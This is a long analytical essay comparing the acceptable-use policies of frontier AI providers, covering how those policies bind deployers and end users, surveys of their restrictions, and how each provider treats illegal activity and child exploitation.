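# Acceptable-use policies of frontier AI providers: what they forbid and what they require people to disclose

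## What an acceptable-use policy is and whom it binds

An acceptable-use policy (AUP) sets out what an AI provider, meaning a company that develops a model and offers it to others, forbids people to do with the model and what it allows only on certain conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic call theirs usage policies, Google calls its a prohibited use policy, and Meta and SpaceXSI (formerly xAI) call theirs acceptable use policies. These policies list content that nobody may generate with the model, such as malware or sexual material involving children, and activities for which nobody may use it, such as fraud. Providers need such rules because a general-purpose model has no fixed use and can draft a scam letter as well as a wedding speech.

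Websites, cloud hosts, employers and schools had acceptable-use policies (AUPs) for their computers and networks long before AI developers did. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) says one of the best parallels is with public libraries that lend out time on 3D printers. A 3D printer can also make almost anything, and some libraries forbid patrons to print untraceable guns or swastikas. Klyman defines an AI developer's AUP as a policy that "determines how a foundation model can or cannot be used". A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. He adds that the policy is legally binding, unlike the advice on suitable uses in a model's documentation.

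### How the policy becomes binding

A provider's published list of forbidden uses binds only those who agree to it. Providers obtain that agreement through terms of service when they host the model themselves, and through a copyright licence when they release it for download.

A hosted model runs on the provider's computers or a cloud company's, and people reach it through an app or an API, the interface by which one program calls another. Individuals who use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, accept Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) by accessing the service, and those terms include the acceptable-use policy. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* for individual users of its chatbot Grok work the same way. Businesses get a separate agreement. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* incorporate the policy by reference, which makes it part of the contract without reprinting it. SpaceXSI's *Terms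 of Service* (2026) for enterprises do the same, and the customer accepts the policy "as it may be updated from time to time", including rules that SpaceXSI has not yet written.

Providers of open-weight models can attach conditions to the licence under which people copy and run the model. They can't close a user's account or switch off a server, because the model's trained parameters, the weights, sit on users' own machines. Under Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, anyone who accesses or uses the model agrees to the policy and promises not to break it or "allow others" to do so. According to Klyman, the Llama 2 licence has spread to more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

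It is unclear whether the conditions would hold up. In a 2024 companion post with the same title as the study, Klyman pointed out that the use restrictions in Responsible AI Licenses, a family of standard licences, were still legally untested and that few people were paid to enforce them. He thought the restrictions could still deter misuse, since most companies and individuals are not bad actors and will follow a clear rule. That seems right for a firm with a legal department, but it is much less convincing for an anonymous person who downloads a model to misuse it.

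### From provider to end user

Most people who use a model do so through a product built by a company other than the model's developer. For example, a travel company might put a chatbot that runs on Claude on its website and buy access to the model through Amazon Web Services (AWS), whose Bedrock service offers models from many developers. In this case, Anthropic is the provider, AWS is the reseller, the travel company is the deployer (the business that builds a product on the model), and the traveller who types a question is the end user.

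Anthropic and AWS have their own contract. Klyman writes that such agreements often contain use restrictions, but outsiders cannot tell how much they change the public policy.

The travel company must follow both Anthropic's rules and AWS's. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists Claude as "sold by Anthropic", so a customer who uses it accepts Anthropic's commercial terms, in their August 2025 version, and its Usage Policy. Before first calling the model, the customer must also submit a form about its intended use, which most other developers' models on Bedrock do not require, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025). Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* require customers to follow the policies of whichever marketplace they buy through, and disclaim responsibility for the marketplace itself.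 Under the same terms, Anthropic's technology on Bedrock ordinarily gives it no access to what customers send or receive, but for a class of "Covered Models" Anthropic may retain the traffic and review it for safety.

Although the traveller has signed nothing with Anthropic, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is worded to apply to "anyone who submits inputs", explicitly including the end users of other companies' products. But Anthropic can most easily enforce the promise made by the travel company, which has agreed that it "and its Users" may use Claude only in compliance with the policy. Under an earlier version of the commercial terms, Anthropic asked customers only for "reasonable efforts" to make their end users comply.

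Other providers bind end users differently. SpaceXSI states that it has no contract with end users, and requires the deployer to hold them to legally enforceable terms and an acceptable-use policy at least as protective of SpaceXSI as its own. OpenAI's services agreement makes customers responsible for everything that happens under their accounts and forbids them to let end users break OpenAI's policies.

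Suppose the traveller gets the chatbot to write phishing emails, which trick people into handing over passwords. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, Anthropic may suspend the travel company's access over a user's violation, even if the company did nothing wrong. If a victim sues Anthropic, the travel company must take over the defence and pay what the court awards. This duty is called an indemnity. The contract caps other liabilities at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, but the cap does not apply to the indemnity. The duty lapses to the extent that Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, lawbreaking or breach of contract gave rise to the claim. It also lapses if Anthropic seriously harms the defence by reporting the claim late or failing to cooperate. OpenAI's older *Business Terms* contained a similar indemnity for violations of its policies. The traveller is bound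 by whatever terms the travel company wrote, and by the law.

Microsoft uses a different kind of resale for some models, including Grok and Llama, which it sells itself through its Foundry service under its own contract with the customer. Here too, the provider keeps a claim against the deployer. Microsoft's model-specific terms name xAI (Microsoft still uses that name for the company) as a "third-party beneficiary with the right to enforce" the Grok policy. A third-party beneficiary is someone outside a contract who has rights under it. Meta has the same standing for Llama, and customers must also indemnify it. Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, also requires the deployer to bind its end users to an enforceable policy and immediately cut off any user it finds in breach.

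Long chains make that claim harder to use, and providers have begun to control who may lengthen them. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) has required platforms that let third parties reach its models directly to get the company's prior approval. Ordinary applications with a model inside them don't need this approval. Anthropic bans unauthorised resale and any service that routes requests through consumer subscriptions. SpaceXSI lets a deployer's customers build further products for further users, but only inside a product, and the first customer stays liable for all of them.

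The terms that bind a particular customer can also differ from the published policy. OpenAI grants selected partners exceptions case by case, and Anthropic reserves the right to tailor its restrictions in contracts with certain governments. Klyman warned in 2024 that private contracts could mislead regulators and the public, who can read only the general policy, about where a model is in use. A weapons manufacturer, for example, might negotiate a permissive contract.

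### Model rules, safety frameworks and criminal law

An AUP governs what users do with a model. People often confuse it with the rules that a company trains the model itself to follow, the best known of which is OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The two can differ in either direction. Klyman observes that many developers train their models to be polite but do not forbid users to generate rude text. A model may also refuse a request that broke no rule, which is why Anthropic tells users that a blocked request is not in itself a sign of a violation.

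In practice, the rules for users also shape the model. OpenAI reported that it removed some material that violated its usage policies from the training data of GPT-4, its 2023 model, and trained the model to refuse certain requests. Meta's list of risks it trained Llama 2 to avoid closely follows the headings of the Llama 2 policy. Klyman cites both as cases of developers building a policy into a model. Because models are trained this way, a user who gets a refusal can easily take it for an accusation of breaking the policy.

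A framework for catastrophic risk, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, applies to the company that writes it, so a customer cannot breach it. In it the company sets out which capabilities it will test for as its models become more dangerous, and what protections it will have in place before it goes further. For example, Anthropic forbids its customers to design biological weapons in its AUP, while in the framework it commits itself to stronger protections once a model could seriously help someone make one.

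AUPs and criminal law overlap, but they don't forbid all the same things. Providers ban some activities that are legal in many places, such as erotic chats (Anthropic) and real-money gambling and academic dishonesty (OpenAI). An act that a policy doesn't mention may still be a crime, and OpenAI warns that its rules are "no substitute for legal requirements". Only a state can prosecute, but a user who breaks the policy may lose an account. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, a business customer that disputes such a decision goes to private arbitration in Dublin or San Francisco. Policy enforcement can also assist criminal enforcement when a provider passes on what it finds, as OpenAI does when it reports apparent child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports.

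### From approving applications to publishing rules

OpenAI's first rules worked more like a permit system than a code of conduct. The changelog in its policies begins in February 2021, when the document was a set of "use case guidelines" for developers who wanted to build on OpenAI's models. According to the first entry, tools that generate tweets and Instagram posts were not permissible. In March 2021 OpenAI added detailed case-by-case requirements. By November the guidelines listed uses that OpenAI would almost always approve and uses that it disallowed, and included a new section on content. In March 2022 OpenAI reorganised the text around "App Review", its process for examining each application.

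OpenAI ended that system in two steps in the autumn of 2022. From 25 October developers still had to submit their applications but no longer had to wait for an answer. From 9 November they did not have to register at all, and OpenAI said it would instead look for violations through automated and manual monitoring. Three weeks later it released ChatGPT to the public. The changelog gives no reason for the switch, but OpenAI could hardly have kept vetting uses one at a time once anyone with a browser could use its model. In February 2023 it merged its separate policies on use cases and content into one set of usage policies.

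The change from application review to a published policy means that developers decide whether their own products are acceptable, and OpenAI checks afterwards instead of deciding beforehand. The policy's wording therefore matters much more, because for most developers it is the only guidance they get before they launch.

Other companies wrote their own policies within months. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2023), dated 14 March, fits on about a page and has three main headings: dangerous or illegal activity, content meant to mislead, and sexually explicit material. It already forbade attempts to get round safety filters. It also forbade automated decisions in fields such as finance, employment and housing, though Google placed that rule under the heading on misleading content.

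Meta released its policy with Llama 2 in July 2023. The policy banned uses involving lawbreaking, physical danger or deception, and a fourth item required anyone building on the model to tell end users about any known dangers of the resulting system. Meta could not monitor what people did with downloaded weights, so it had reason to make them responsible for some of the warnings.

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), in force from 15 September, separated rules for everyone from rules for businesses. Businesses could not use Claude for political campaigning, social scoring or automated decisions on credit, jobs and housing. They could use it to give consumers legal, medical or financial advice only if a qualified professional reviewed the content first and the business disclosed that it was using Anthropic's services. The policy also banned law-enforcement uses, but American agencies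 could use Claude for back-office work, finding missing persons and other applications that did not impair people's liberty or rights. Much of the later argument about AUPs concerns provisions like these last two, which permit a use only on certain conditions or only for some customers.

### Klyman's count

Kevin Klyman, a researcher affiliated with Stanford and Harvard, made the first systematic count of what these policies contain. He started from an existing list of foundation model developers and checked each one's terms of service for content restrictions that plausibly covered its models. Where he found none, he checked the licence of the developer's main model, and then any separate document that the terms or the licence made binding. He found policies from 30 developers as of April 2024. Nineteen of the developers were headquartered in the United States, and twelve released the weights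 of their main model. Fifteen of the policies were in terms of service, ten were separate documents, and five were in model licences, all from open-weight developers.

Klyman then went through the policies line by line. He drew his categories from the texts instead of starting with a list of harms, and marked a policy under a category only if it used nearly identical language. This produced a grid of 30 developers by 127 distinct restrictions.

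The most common restrictions were on misinformation or disinformation and on harassment or abuse, each of which appeared in 26 of the 30 policies. Restrictions on privacy violations, discrimination and harm to children each appeared in 21. Far fewer developers mentioned political content (9), medical advice (8), weapons (7), surveillance (7) or plagiarism (4). Anthropic had the longest list, with 69 restrictions. OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere each had 46, and Writer, a smaller American company, had 14.

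These figures count only explicit mentions, so an omission does not necessarily mean that a company allowed the conduct. Nine developers did not name child abuse material, but most policies contain a general ban on unlawful content, which covers it. Similarly, the gap between Anthropic's 69 and Writer's 14 reflects how finely each company itemised its rules at least as much as how much it forbade. Low numbers are more informative for conduct that is often legal, such as political campaigning or surveillance, because a general ban on crime does not cover it. Companies have to forbid such uses explicitly, and in 2024 most did not.

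Klyman concluded that AUPs are an early form of self-regulation, with real influence on the market but weak accountability. The developers alone decide what is acceptable. Some also use their AUPs to keep competitors from training models on their outputs, which serves business more than safety. Developers disclose little about enforcement. Of ten leading developers in a 2023 Stanford survey that Klyman cites, three explained how they enforced their policies and only two gave users any justification when they did so. He did not think stricter enforcement would be a simple fix, since it could mean closer surveillance of users, more refusals of harmless requests and less room for independent safety research.

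Governments had done little to change this self-regulation by the time Klyman wrote. The European Union's AI Act required providers of general-purpose models to disclose their acceptable-use policies to regulators and to companies building on the models, but it did not require them to ban any particular use or to enforce the bans they had. China had gone further. Its 2023 rules required providers to act against illegal use, and official guidance of February 2024 listed 31 risks to guard against, including subversion of state power. The self-regulation Klyman describes was thus mainly Western. His sample supports this, since the policies of two Chinese companies, Baidu and DeepSeek, closely followed the language of the state's guidance.

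His grid records the policies as they stood in spring 2024, and the providers have rewritten them since. In October 2025, OpenAI replaced its separate rules for each service with one set for all of them. It revised those rules again a year later. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) summarises the changes, which include the approval requirement for platforms that pass on direct access to its models. Anthropic has replaced its flat ban on political campaigning with rules against deceptive political content, while OpenAI still bans campaigning outright.

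## Three ways of writing the rules, and the case for each

Providers' policies have diverged in form since Klyman's count. Anthropic lists 88 bans under fifteen headings, then adds conditions, definitions and exclusions. Google lists twenty bans on a single page and reserves the right to make exceptions. Companies that release their models' weights can write limits on use into the licence instead, though several have stopped doing so.

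Detailed rules help a business find out whether the provider will accept a product before launching it. Providers benefit from general wording because they can't foresee what people will try next.

### Long, tiered rules: Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic divides its policy into three tiers. The universal standards apply to everyone and ban uses ranging from chemical weapons to spam. The second tier covers high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants or adjusting a patient's medication. Anthropic permits these if a qualified person reviews what the model recommends and the person affected learns that AI was involved. Machines that could hurt someone must meet separate safety conditions. The last tier adds guidelines for consumer chatbots, for products aimed at minors, and for agents, which are AI systems that use browsers and other tools to carry out tasks by themselves. A chatbot that gives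 teenagers medical advice falls under all three tiers, so it must respect the bans, have a qualified person check the advice and follow the guidelines for minors.

Much of the policy explains what the rules don't restrict. Security researchers may attack a system if its owner has authorised them. Explaining how investing works is general information, while telling a particular person which fund to buy is a high-risk recommendation. In cybersecurity and the life sciences, where the same knowledge is useful to attackers and defenders, customers can apply to a verification programme that gives those who qualify access with adjusted safeguards.

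Anthropic published this version on 8 October 2026, and it took effect on 12 November. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications. Claude had taken on longer and more independent work, so the rules needed new examples, and the company had seen new kinds of misuse in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance. For instance, state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and invented news sites. Anthropic already banned this, but the bans were spread across its sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. It combined them in a new section on deceptive political and commercial campaigns.

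Some of the changes go beyond clarification. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) compares the old and new texts for readers in marketing. Marketers may no longer build a dozen supposedly independent websites praising one product to get search engines and chatbots to repeat the praise, but political campaigns no longer face a flat ban on using personal data to target individual voters. Automatically generated journalism is no longer on the high-risk list, which has gone from seven broad categories to eleven narrower areas and six kinds of physical action.

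Anthropic has also changed which uses fall in the high-risk tier. Its *Usage policy update* of August 2025 limited the tier's conditions to output that reaches consumers. The conditions now depend on whether the model's recommendation concerns a particular individual. A company that used Claude to rate its own staff could plausibly have thought itself exempt in 2025, but performance evaluation is now on the list of high-risk uses.

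The change to the enforcement paragraph affects the most customers. Previously, Anthropic could act if it learned of a violation. Now it can act if it suspects one, although, as Rijo points out, it has also added milder responses such as a warning. The lower threshold weakens one benefit of detailed rules, since a customer who has studied and obeyed all 88 bans can still lose access on a suspicion.

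OpenAI arranges its rules in five groups: protecting people, respecting privacy, keeping young people safe, empowering people, and training other models. Many entries are short phrases with no definition, such as "academic dishonesty". OpenAI writes the conditions for high-risk uses into its bans instead of giving those uses a separate tier. For example, it forbids customers from automating high-stakes actions in fields such as housing and insurance "without human review".

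OpenAI decides on exceptions case by case, considering who the partner is, the intended use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments. Each approval covers only that partner and that use, under those conditions. OpenAI gives national-security work as an example. In 2022, OpenAI stopped reviewing every application, and these exceptions bring back a small version of that system for the hardest cases.

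OpenAI's summary of the November 2026 revision lists four changes. The company clarified its ban on training rival models with its outputs, clarified its rules on young people and high-stakes uses, wrote its national-security principles into the policy, and added the approval requirement for platforms that pass on access. According to a statement on the update reported by the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 in *OpenAI更新使用政策，模型路由器、AI网关提供访问权限前需经审批* (2026), approved platforms must match OpenAI's safeguards, investigate violations and coordinate enforcement.

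OpenAI defends its rule on training on safety grounds, saying that a model trained on OpenAI's outputs can pick up the capabilities without the safeguards. The reason is sound, but it doesn't fit the rule very well, because the rule covers only models meant as alternatives to or substitutes for OpenAI's own. That includes a harmless rival chatbot but not a hazardous specialist model that competes with nothing OpenAI sells. Klyman's complaint that such clauses serve business more than safety still seems fair.

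The best argument for long rules is that most customers have nobody at the provider to ask. A team that makes recruitment software can read in Anthropic's policy that ranking candidates requires human review, and can work out from the exclusions that drafting a job advert does not. For product teams, the exclusions are as useful as the list of high-risk areas, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, a German guide to the changes. Cornelißen also notes that once a rule is written down explicitly, a client or the company's in-house lawyers can hold the team to it, even if Anthropic was already enforcing it. A customer who has lost access can ask which rule it broke, a question that is much harder to press when the policy consists of broad principles.

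### Short, general rules: Google and SpaceXSI

Google's policy has four headings: dangerous or illegal activities; the security of Google's and other people's services; sexually explicit, violent or hateful material; and deception. Most of the twenty items under them are a line or two long. At the end, Google says it may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where substantial benefits to the public outweigh the harm.

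Anthropic forbids users to depict sex acts and makes no exception for literature. A novelist who asks for help with a sex scene therefore breaks the rule, and so, read literally, does a nurse who writes a frank leaflet on contraception. Google also bans sexually explicit content, but its example is content made for pornography or sexual gratification, and its policy says it may make exceptions for artistic or educational work. This lets Google reach a sensible result in both cases without having anticipated either. The weakness is that users can't count on an exception, because Google decides whether one applies and the policy offers no procedure for asking first.

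General rules also last longer. Google has not changed its text since 17 December 2024, while Anthropic has replaced its policy twice and OpenAI has updated its own three times. Google's broad headings also cover uses that the examples under them don't describe well. Most of the examples are about "generating or distributing content", which fits a chatbot better than an agent that logs into someone else's server and deletes files. But an owner who lets an agent do that has plainly compromised the security of another's service, which falls under one of the broader headings.

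SpaceXSI tells people they are free to use its models on condition that they "be a good human", act safely and responsibly, comply with the law, harm nobody and respect its guardrails. Its August 2026 policy gives examples under three headings. The policy is general but not especially tidy, since it bans unauthorised actions on behalf of others twice and puts both animal cruelty and automated decisions about people's jobs under the heading on complying with the law. It is permissive mostly because it leaves things out, with no rule against political campaigning, adult fiction or gambling as such, each of which at least one competitor restricts.

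Supporters of this approach can argue that adults and businesses already answer to the law, and that a provider should add rules only where its models create a special danger. People are also more likely to read one page than the seventeen in the PDF version of Anthropic's policy. And no one can easily defend a new kind of fraud by saying it wasn't on the list.

But no company can test a product against the idea of a good human. The short page may also not contain all the rules. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, found Google's terms the hardest to assemble, because the conditions for the Gemini API, the conditions for Google's APIs in general and the policy on generative AI are in separate places. Google's restriction on professional advice, for example, is in the general API terms but not in the one-page policy, so a developer who reads only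 that page could miss it.

### Conditions attached to open weights

Meta's policy for Llama 4, released in April 2025, has the four headings of the Llama 2 policy and a fifth, which prohibits connecting the model to tools designed to generate unlawful content or do harm. The licence sets further conditions that have little to do with misuse. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out needs separate permission from Meta. People and companies based in the European Union get no rights to the multimodal models, though they may use other companies' products that contain them. If a licensee breaks the terms, Meta can end the licence, and the licensee must then delete the model.

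Other developers have moved away from such conditions. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 under a licence that forbade a list of uses, including any military use. A month later it released R1 under the MIT licence, a short standard licence that lets people do almost anything if they keep the copyright notice. Alibaba released its Qwen3 models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which also sets no limits on use. Google attached a prohibited-use policy to the first three generations of Gemma, its family of open-weight models, but released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0. DeepSeek still restricts what people do with the models on its own servers, but leaves the same conduct to the law once they have downloaded the weights.

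Meta has called Llama open source, but critics object on principle. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires that a licence not restrict use in any particular field. Its 2024 definition of open-source AI also includes the freedom to use a system for any purpose without asking permission. A licence that bans certain uses meets neither definition. Such bans would also create practical problems if they became common. Developers build software from hundreds of components, and if every author added a list of banned uses, nobody could be sure that the finished product was lawful to run. Authors would also disagree about what to ban, since one might ban military work and another abortion services.

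Defenders of the conditions reply that a model differs from an ordinary program because one set of weights can serve so many harmful purposes and its developer can't take it back. They would rather give up the label than drop the conditions. Advocates of Responsible AI Licenses, for instance, treat open access and responsible use as separate goals and try to serve both. Defenders can also argue that some companies would not release a model at all if they couldn't attach conditions, which would leave the public with less access.

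The objectors are right that calling a model with use restrictions "open source" misleads people who rely on the term's established meaning. Such a model has open weights, which is a different thing. Whether the restrictions do any good depends more on competing models than on how open source is defined. Meta's conditions can influence a law-abiding company that wants Llama in particular, but they do little about a determined abuser, who can download a comparable model under the MIT licence without agreeing to any conditions on its use. Meta's licence also depends partly on whether copyright protects a model's weights, which courts have not settled.

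### Davidson and colleagues' comparison

Davidson and colleagues, most of them at the University of Bath, set out to compare how specific different providers' rules are. They collected the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in November 2025 and found no changes when they submitted their paper in January. They listed each clause of Anthropic's terms, the most comprehensive set, looked for equivalents in the other four, and added any clauses that Anthropic's terms lacked. They summarised the result in a table of fifteen categories, marking the ones each company's terms mention.

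Davidson and colleagues found rules in all fifteen categories for Anthropic, thirteen for OpenAI, ten for Google, eight for DeepSeek and seven for xAI. All five companies have rules on illegal activity, incitement to violence, child safety and abuse of the platform. Only Anthropic and OpenAI were found to have rules on weapons or on surveillance and law enforcement. The study also found large differences within categories, where Google and DeepSeek often had a few broad clauses and Anthropic had a long list.

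The ranking partly depends on the choice of categories. They come from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own headings, so Anthropic was almost certain to score at least fifteen. A rule that neither company treats as a topic, such as SpaceXSI's current ban on removing watermarks, has no row of its own. Klyman instead drew his categories from all thirty policies he studied.

Several of the blank cells also look wrong, or at least out of date, when set beside the policies themselves.

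| Cell left blank | What the provider's policy forbids | Date of that policy |
|---|---|---|
| Google, privacy | Violating privacy, for example by using personal data or biometrics without legally required consent | December 2024 |
| Google, surveillance | Tracking or monitoring people without their consent | December 2024 |
| Google, computer systems | Malware, and disruption of other people's infrastructure or services | December 2024 |
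| xAI, weapons | Developing biological or chemical weapons or weapons of mass destruction | August 2026 |
| xAI, computer systems | Hacking | August 2026 |
| OpenAI, critical infrastructure | Destroying, compromising or breaching another's system or property | November 2026 |

Google's text was already in force when the researchers collected it, so they either missed these clauses or applied a very strict standard. They mention the tracking clause in their prose. They also write that all five companies have some language on fraud, deception or scams, yet DeepSeek's cell for fraud is blank. The xAI and OpenAI entries are less certain because both companies have revised their policies since November 2025, and we can't tell from the later texts whether the researchers overlooked a clause or the company added it afterwards.

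With its three cells filled in, Google reaches thirteen, the same as OpenAI. A one-page policy can therefore touch on nearly as many subjects as a seventeen-page one. The longer policy mainly adds detail within each subject, which a table of yes-or-no marks can't measure.

The biggest change since the study concerns sexual images of real people. Davidson and colleagues wrote in January 2026, while Grok users were generating sexualised pictures of women and children. The researchers cite a count from *Wired* of at least 20,000 such pictures since 25 December. They found no clause specifically against intimate images of adults made without consent in the terms of xAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek. Google already had one, as did OpenAI in its October 2025 text. SpaceXSI now forbids users to undress real people with its models, and Anthropic now forbids both intimate images made without consent and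 tools for making them. Anthropic's old policy would still have caught most such images under its general ban on sexually explicit content.

### Does a longer list give better notice?

Davidson and colleagues complain that the terms are often highly specific and yet vague or contradictory. They are mainly concerned about researchers, who must guess whether a ban on inferring emotions or profiling people covers their studies. But they did not interview any researchers, and they say this part of their argument needs checking with the people affected.

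One of their examples is health. Under OpenAI's service terms, its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any condition, but in January 2026 the company launched ChatGPT Health and reported that over 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. The terms and the marketing are in real tension, but a shorter policy would not have removed it. Anthropic's case is weaker evidence. It treated medical uses as high-risk when it launched Claude for Healthcare the same month, but it permits high-risk uses on conditions, so the launch did not contradict its rules. Anthropic's new policy is also more precise about one task the company had advertised, reviewing requests for insurers to authorise care in advance. A person must review a refusal, but where the law permits, a full approval of care ordered by a clinician does not need human review.

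But more text does not always bring more precision. Anthropic's new policy forbids "sustained and needless" cruelty towards its models. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (2026) points out that Anthropic sets no exact threshold. The company has said that ordinary frustration, dark fiction and testing remain acceptable, but it said so in its announcement, not in the policy that binds its users. Someone who reads only the policy therefore cannot tell where the rule stops.

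Long lists also tend to overlap. Anthropic gathered its rules on fake accounts into one section but left similar rules in the sections on disinformation and elections. The disinformation rule makes an exception for clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction. The rule on deceptive campaigns has no such exception, but covers only campaigns intended to mislead. The author of a plainly labelled spoof news site is probably safe under both, but has to compare the two rules to find out.

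Readers of a detailed policy assume that it permits any lawful conduct it doesn't mention. This assumption can be useful. When Anthropic took automated journalism off the high-risk list, publishers could conclude that it no longer required a human to review each article, which they could not have learned from a policy made of principles. But the assumption also encourages people to look for gaps, and a provider that wants to close them has to keep adding clauses.

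Lawyers have long debated this choice as one between rules, such as a speed limit, and standards, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. The legal scholar and economist Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules take more work to write but less to follow and apply, so they are more worthwhile when the same question comes up often. That reasoning supports using both in acceptable-use policies. Thousands of companies build hiring tools and medical chatbots and face much the same questions, which a provider can answer once and in detail. A provider gains far less from drafting precise terms for rare conduct such as cruelty to a chatbot, and general wording will better cover frauds that nobody has invented yet.

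Longer policies probably give businesses better notice on the subjects those policies treat carefully. The advantage for individuals is doubtful, because a detailed rule gives no notice to someone who never opens the document. Davidson and colleagues cite research showing that people seldom read terms of service and that privacy policies have grown longer and harder to read over two decades.

An experiment could test whether the detail in a long policy helps developers understand the rules. Researchers could give developers the same twenty borderline products and either a long policy or a short one, ask which products the provider would allow, and compare the answers with the decisions of the provider's own reviewers. If developers with the long policy agreed more often with the reviewers and with one another, the detail would be helping them understand the rules. If they agreed no more often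 and took twice as long, the detail would be slowing them down without that benefit.

Providers could also publish evidence that outsiders can't get: how many accounts they act against under each clause, how many of those users appeal, and how often the appeals succeed. A clause with many successful appeals is probably unclear, and one that nobody invokes may be unnecessary. Anthropic could also have its reviewers judge one set of old cases under both the 2025 and the 2026 policy. If most of the changes are clarifications, as the company says, the verdicts should hardly differ.

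Counting violations before and after a rewrite would be less informative. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that requests breaking its election rules appeared in about 0.002% of 250,000 conversations sampled from a single week. That is roughly five conversations, far too few to show whether new wording has changed anyone's behaviour. The new election rules also took effect nine days after the vote, when political requests would have fallen regardless of the policy.

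## What every provider forbids: crime, exploitation, terrorism and violence

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXSI all forbid people to use their models for crime, the sexual exploitation of children, terrorism or violence. Few people object to these bans, and most of the conduct is criminal almost everywhere, so the exact wording seldom matters in obvious cases. The wording matters more when an act is legal in one country and a crime in another, or when someone writes about violence without intending any.

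### Illegal activity, and whose law counts

Every provider has a general ban on breaking the law, so it doesn't have to list each crime. Anthropic forbids users to violate "any other applicable laws or regulations in your jurisdiction". SpaceXSI bans content that is illegal under "the applicable law in the relevant jurisdiction" but doesn't specify the jurisdiction, which could be the user's country, the United States, or wherever the content ends up. Google refers only to "applicable law or regulations". Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* has a similar phrase, and the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* adds examples ranging from terrorism to "any other criminal activity". OpenAI bans "illicit activities, goods, or services" and mentions no jurisdiction. "Illicit" usually means illegal but can also mean merely disreputable, and OpenAI doesn't define it.

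Suppose a licensed cannabis shop in Canada, where recreational use has been legal since 2018, wants a model to write its ordering page. Anthropic's rule on drugs applies to people who "illegally" produce, acquire, sell or distribute them, so it doesn't cover the shop. SpaceXSI lets customers operate in a regulated industry if they follow its regulations, and a lawful sale is hard to call illicit under OpenAI's rule. Google's policy is less clear because it forbids instructions for accessing "illegal or regulated substances, goods, or services", which could describe a cannabis ordering page. But Google gives this as an example of facilitating illegal activity, so the shop could argue that a legal sale falls outside the rule. Meta's policy is the least favourable to the shop because it lists "regulated/controlled substances" alongside illegal drugs among activities that risk death or injury,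 whether or not the sale is lawful.

When a sale crosses a border, the wording of providers' policies can point to different countries' laws. An American dealer in wartime memorabilia can legally sell a swastika flag at home, but distributing one in Germany is a crime, with exceptions for purposes such as teaching and art. If the dealer has a model write listings for German buyers, "your jurisdiction" in Anthropic's policy suggests American law, while "applicable law" in Google's could include German law. But Anthropic's consumer terms separately bar use that breaks "any applicable law or regulation", without mentioning where the user is, so the dealer shouldn't rely on the difference.

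A general ban on illegality also requires users to obey laws that other countries would regard as unjust. In Thailand, insulting the king carries up to fifteen years in prison. Read literally, Anthropic's policy forbids a student in Bangkok to ask Claude for a satirical poem about the king, while a student in Stockholm may do so. SpaceXSI's rule has this effect most directly, because it covers content that local law prohibits. OpenAI's vaguer term, "illicit", leaves room to argue that the poem is allowed. None of the five providers makes an exception for laws that violate human rights, even though Anthropic forbids governments to use Claude to find content to censor and OpenAI forbids uses that interfere with people's exercise of human rights. A provider can decline to enforce its rule against the Bangkok student, but the student can't know in advance that it will.

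Prostitution is legal in some countries, including Germany and New Zealand. Anthropic's June 2024 policy listed it as an example of "any illegal activity", so a licensed German business could argue that the ban didn't cover its work. Anthropic now bans "human trafficking or prostitution" as a separate item, which weakens that argument, though the heading still refers to illegal activity. The business could make the same argument under Meta's policy, which lists "sexual solicitation" as an example of unlawful activity. The other three providers don't mention the subject.

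### Exploitation of children and adults

Providers' bans on the sexual exploitation of children are the least open to dispute. Anthropic and OpenAI both ban child sexual abuse material (CSAM), including AI-generated material, as well as grooming (winning a child's trust in order to abuse them), sextortion (blackmail over sexual images) and sexual roleplay involving minors. Anthropic forbids advice on hiding abuse and content designed to impersonate a minor. It also forbids sexualising minors "including in fictional settings".

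Anthropic defines a child as anyone under 18, "regardless of jurisdiction". The age of consent is 14 in Germany and 16 in Britain, but a user in either country who asks for sexualised writing about a 17-year-old still breaks the rule. OpenAI's policy has much the same effect because it protects "anyone under 18". Google, Meta and SpaceXSI state no age in their policies, so the outcome of a dispute about a 17-year-old character would depend on the law or on whoever reviewed the case.

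Google has the widest wording, banning content that "relates to child sexual abuse or exploitation". Read strictly, this covers a charity's leaflet on the warning signs of abuse, which would need Google's exception for educational work. In 2024 Anthropic similarly forbade users to "facilitate or depict child abuse of any form", which literally covered a survivor's memoir, but it has since removed "depict".

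OpenAI also forbids exposing minors to graphic sexual or violent content, promoting unhealthy dieting to them, and encouraging them to take part in dangerous challenges. Meta forbids omitting age checks that the law requires.

Only Anthropic and Meta name human trafficking, but this makes little difference to what the policies forbid. A labour broker who has a model write job adverts that hide the debts migrants will owe on arrival breaks all five policies, because the three that don't name trafficking still forbid fraud and crime.

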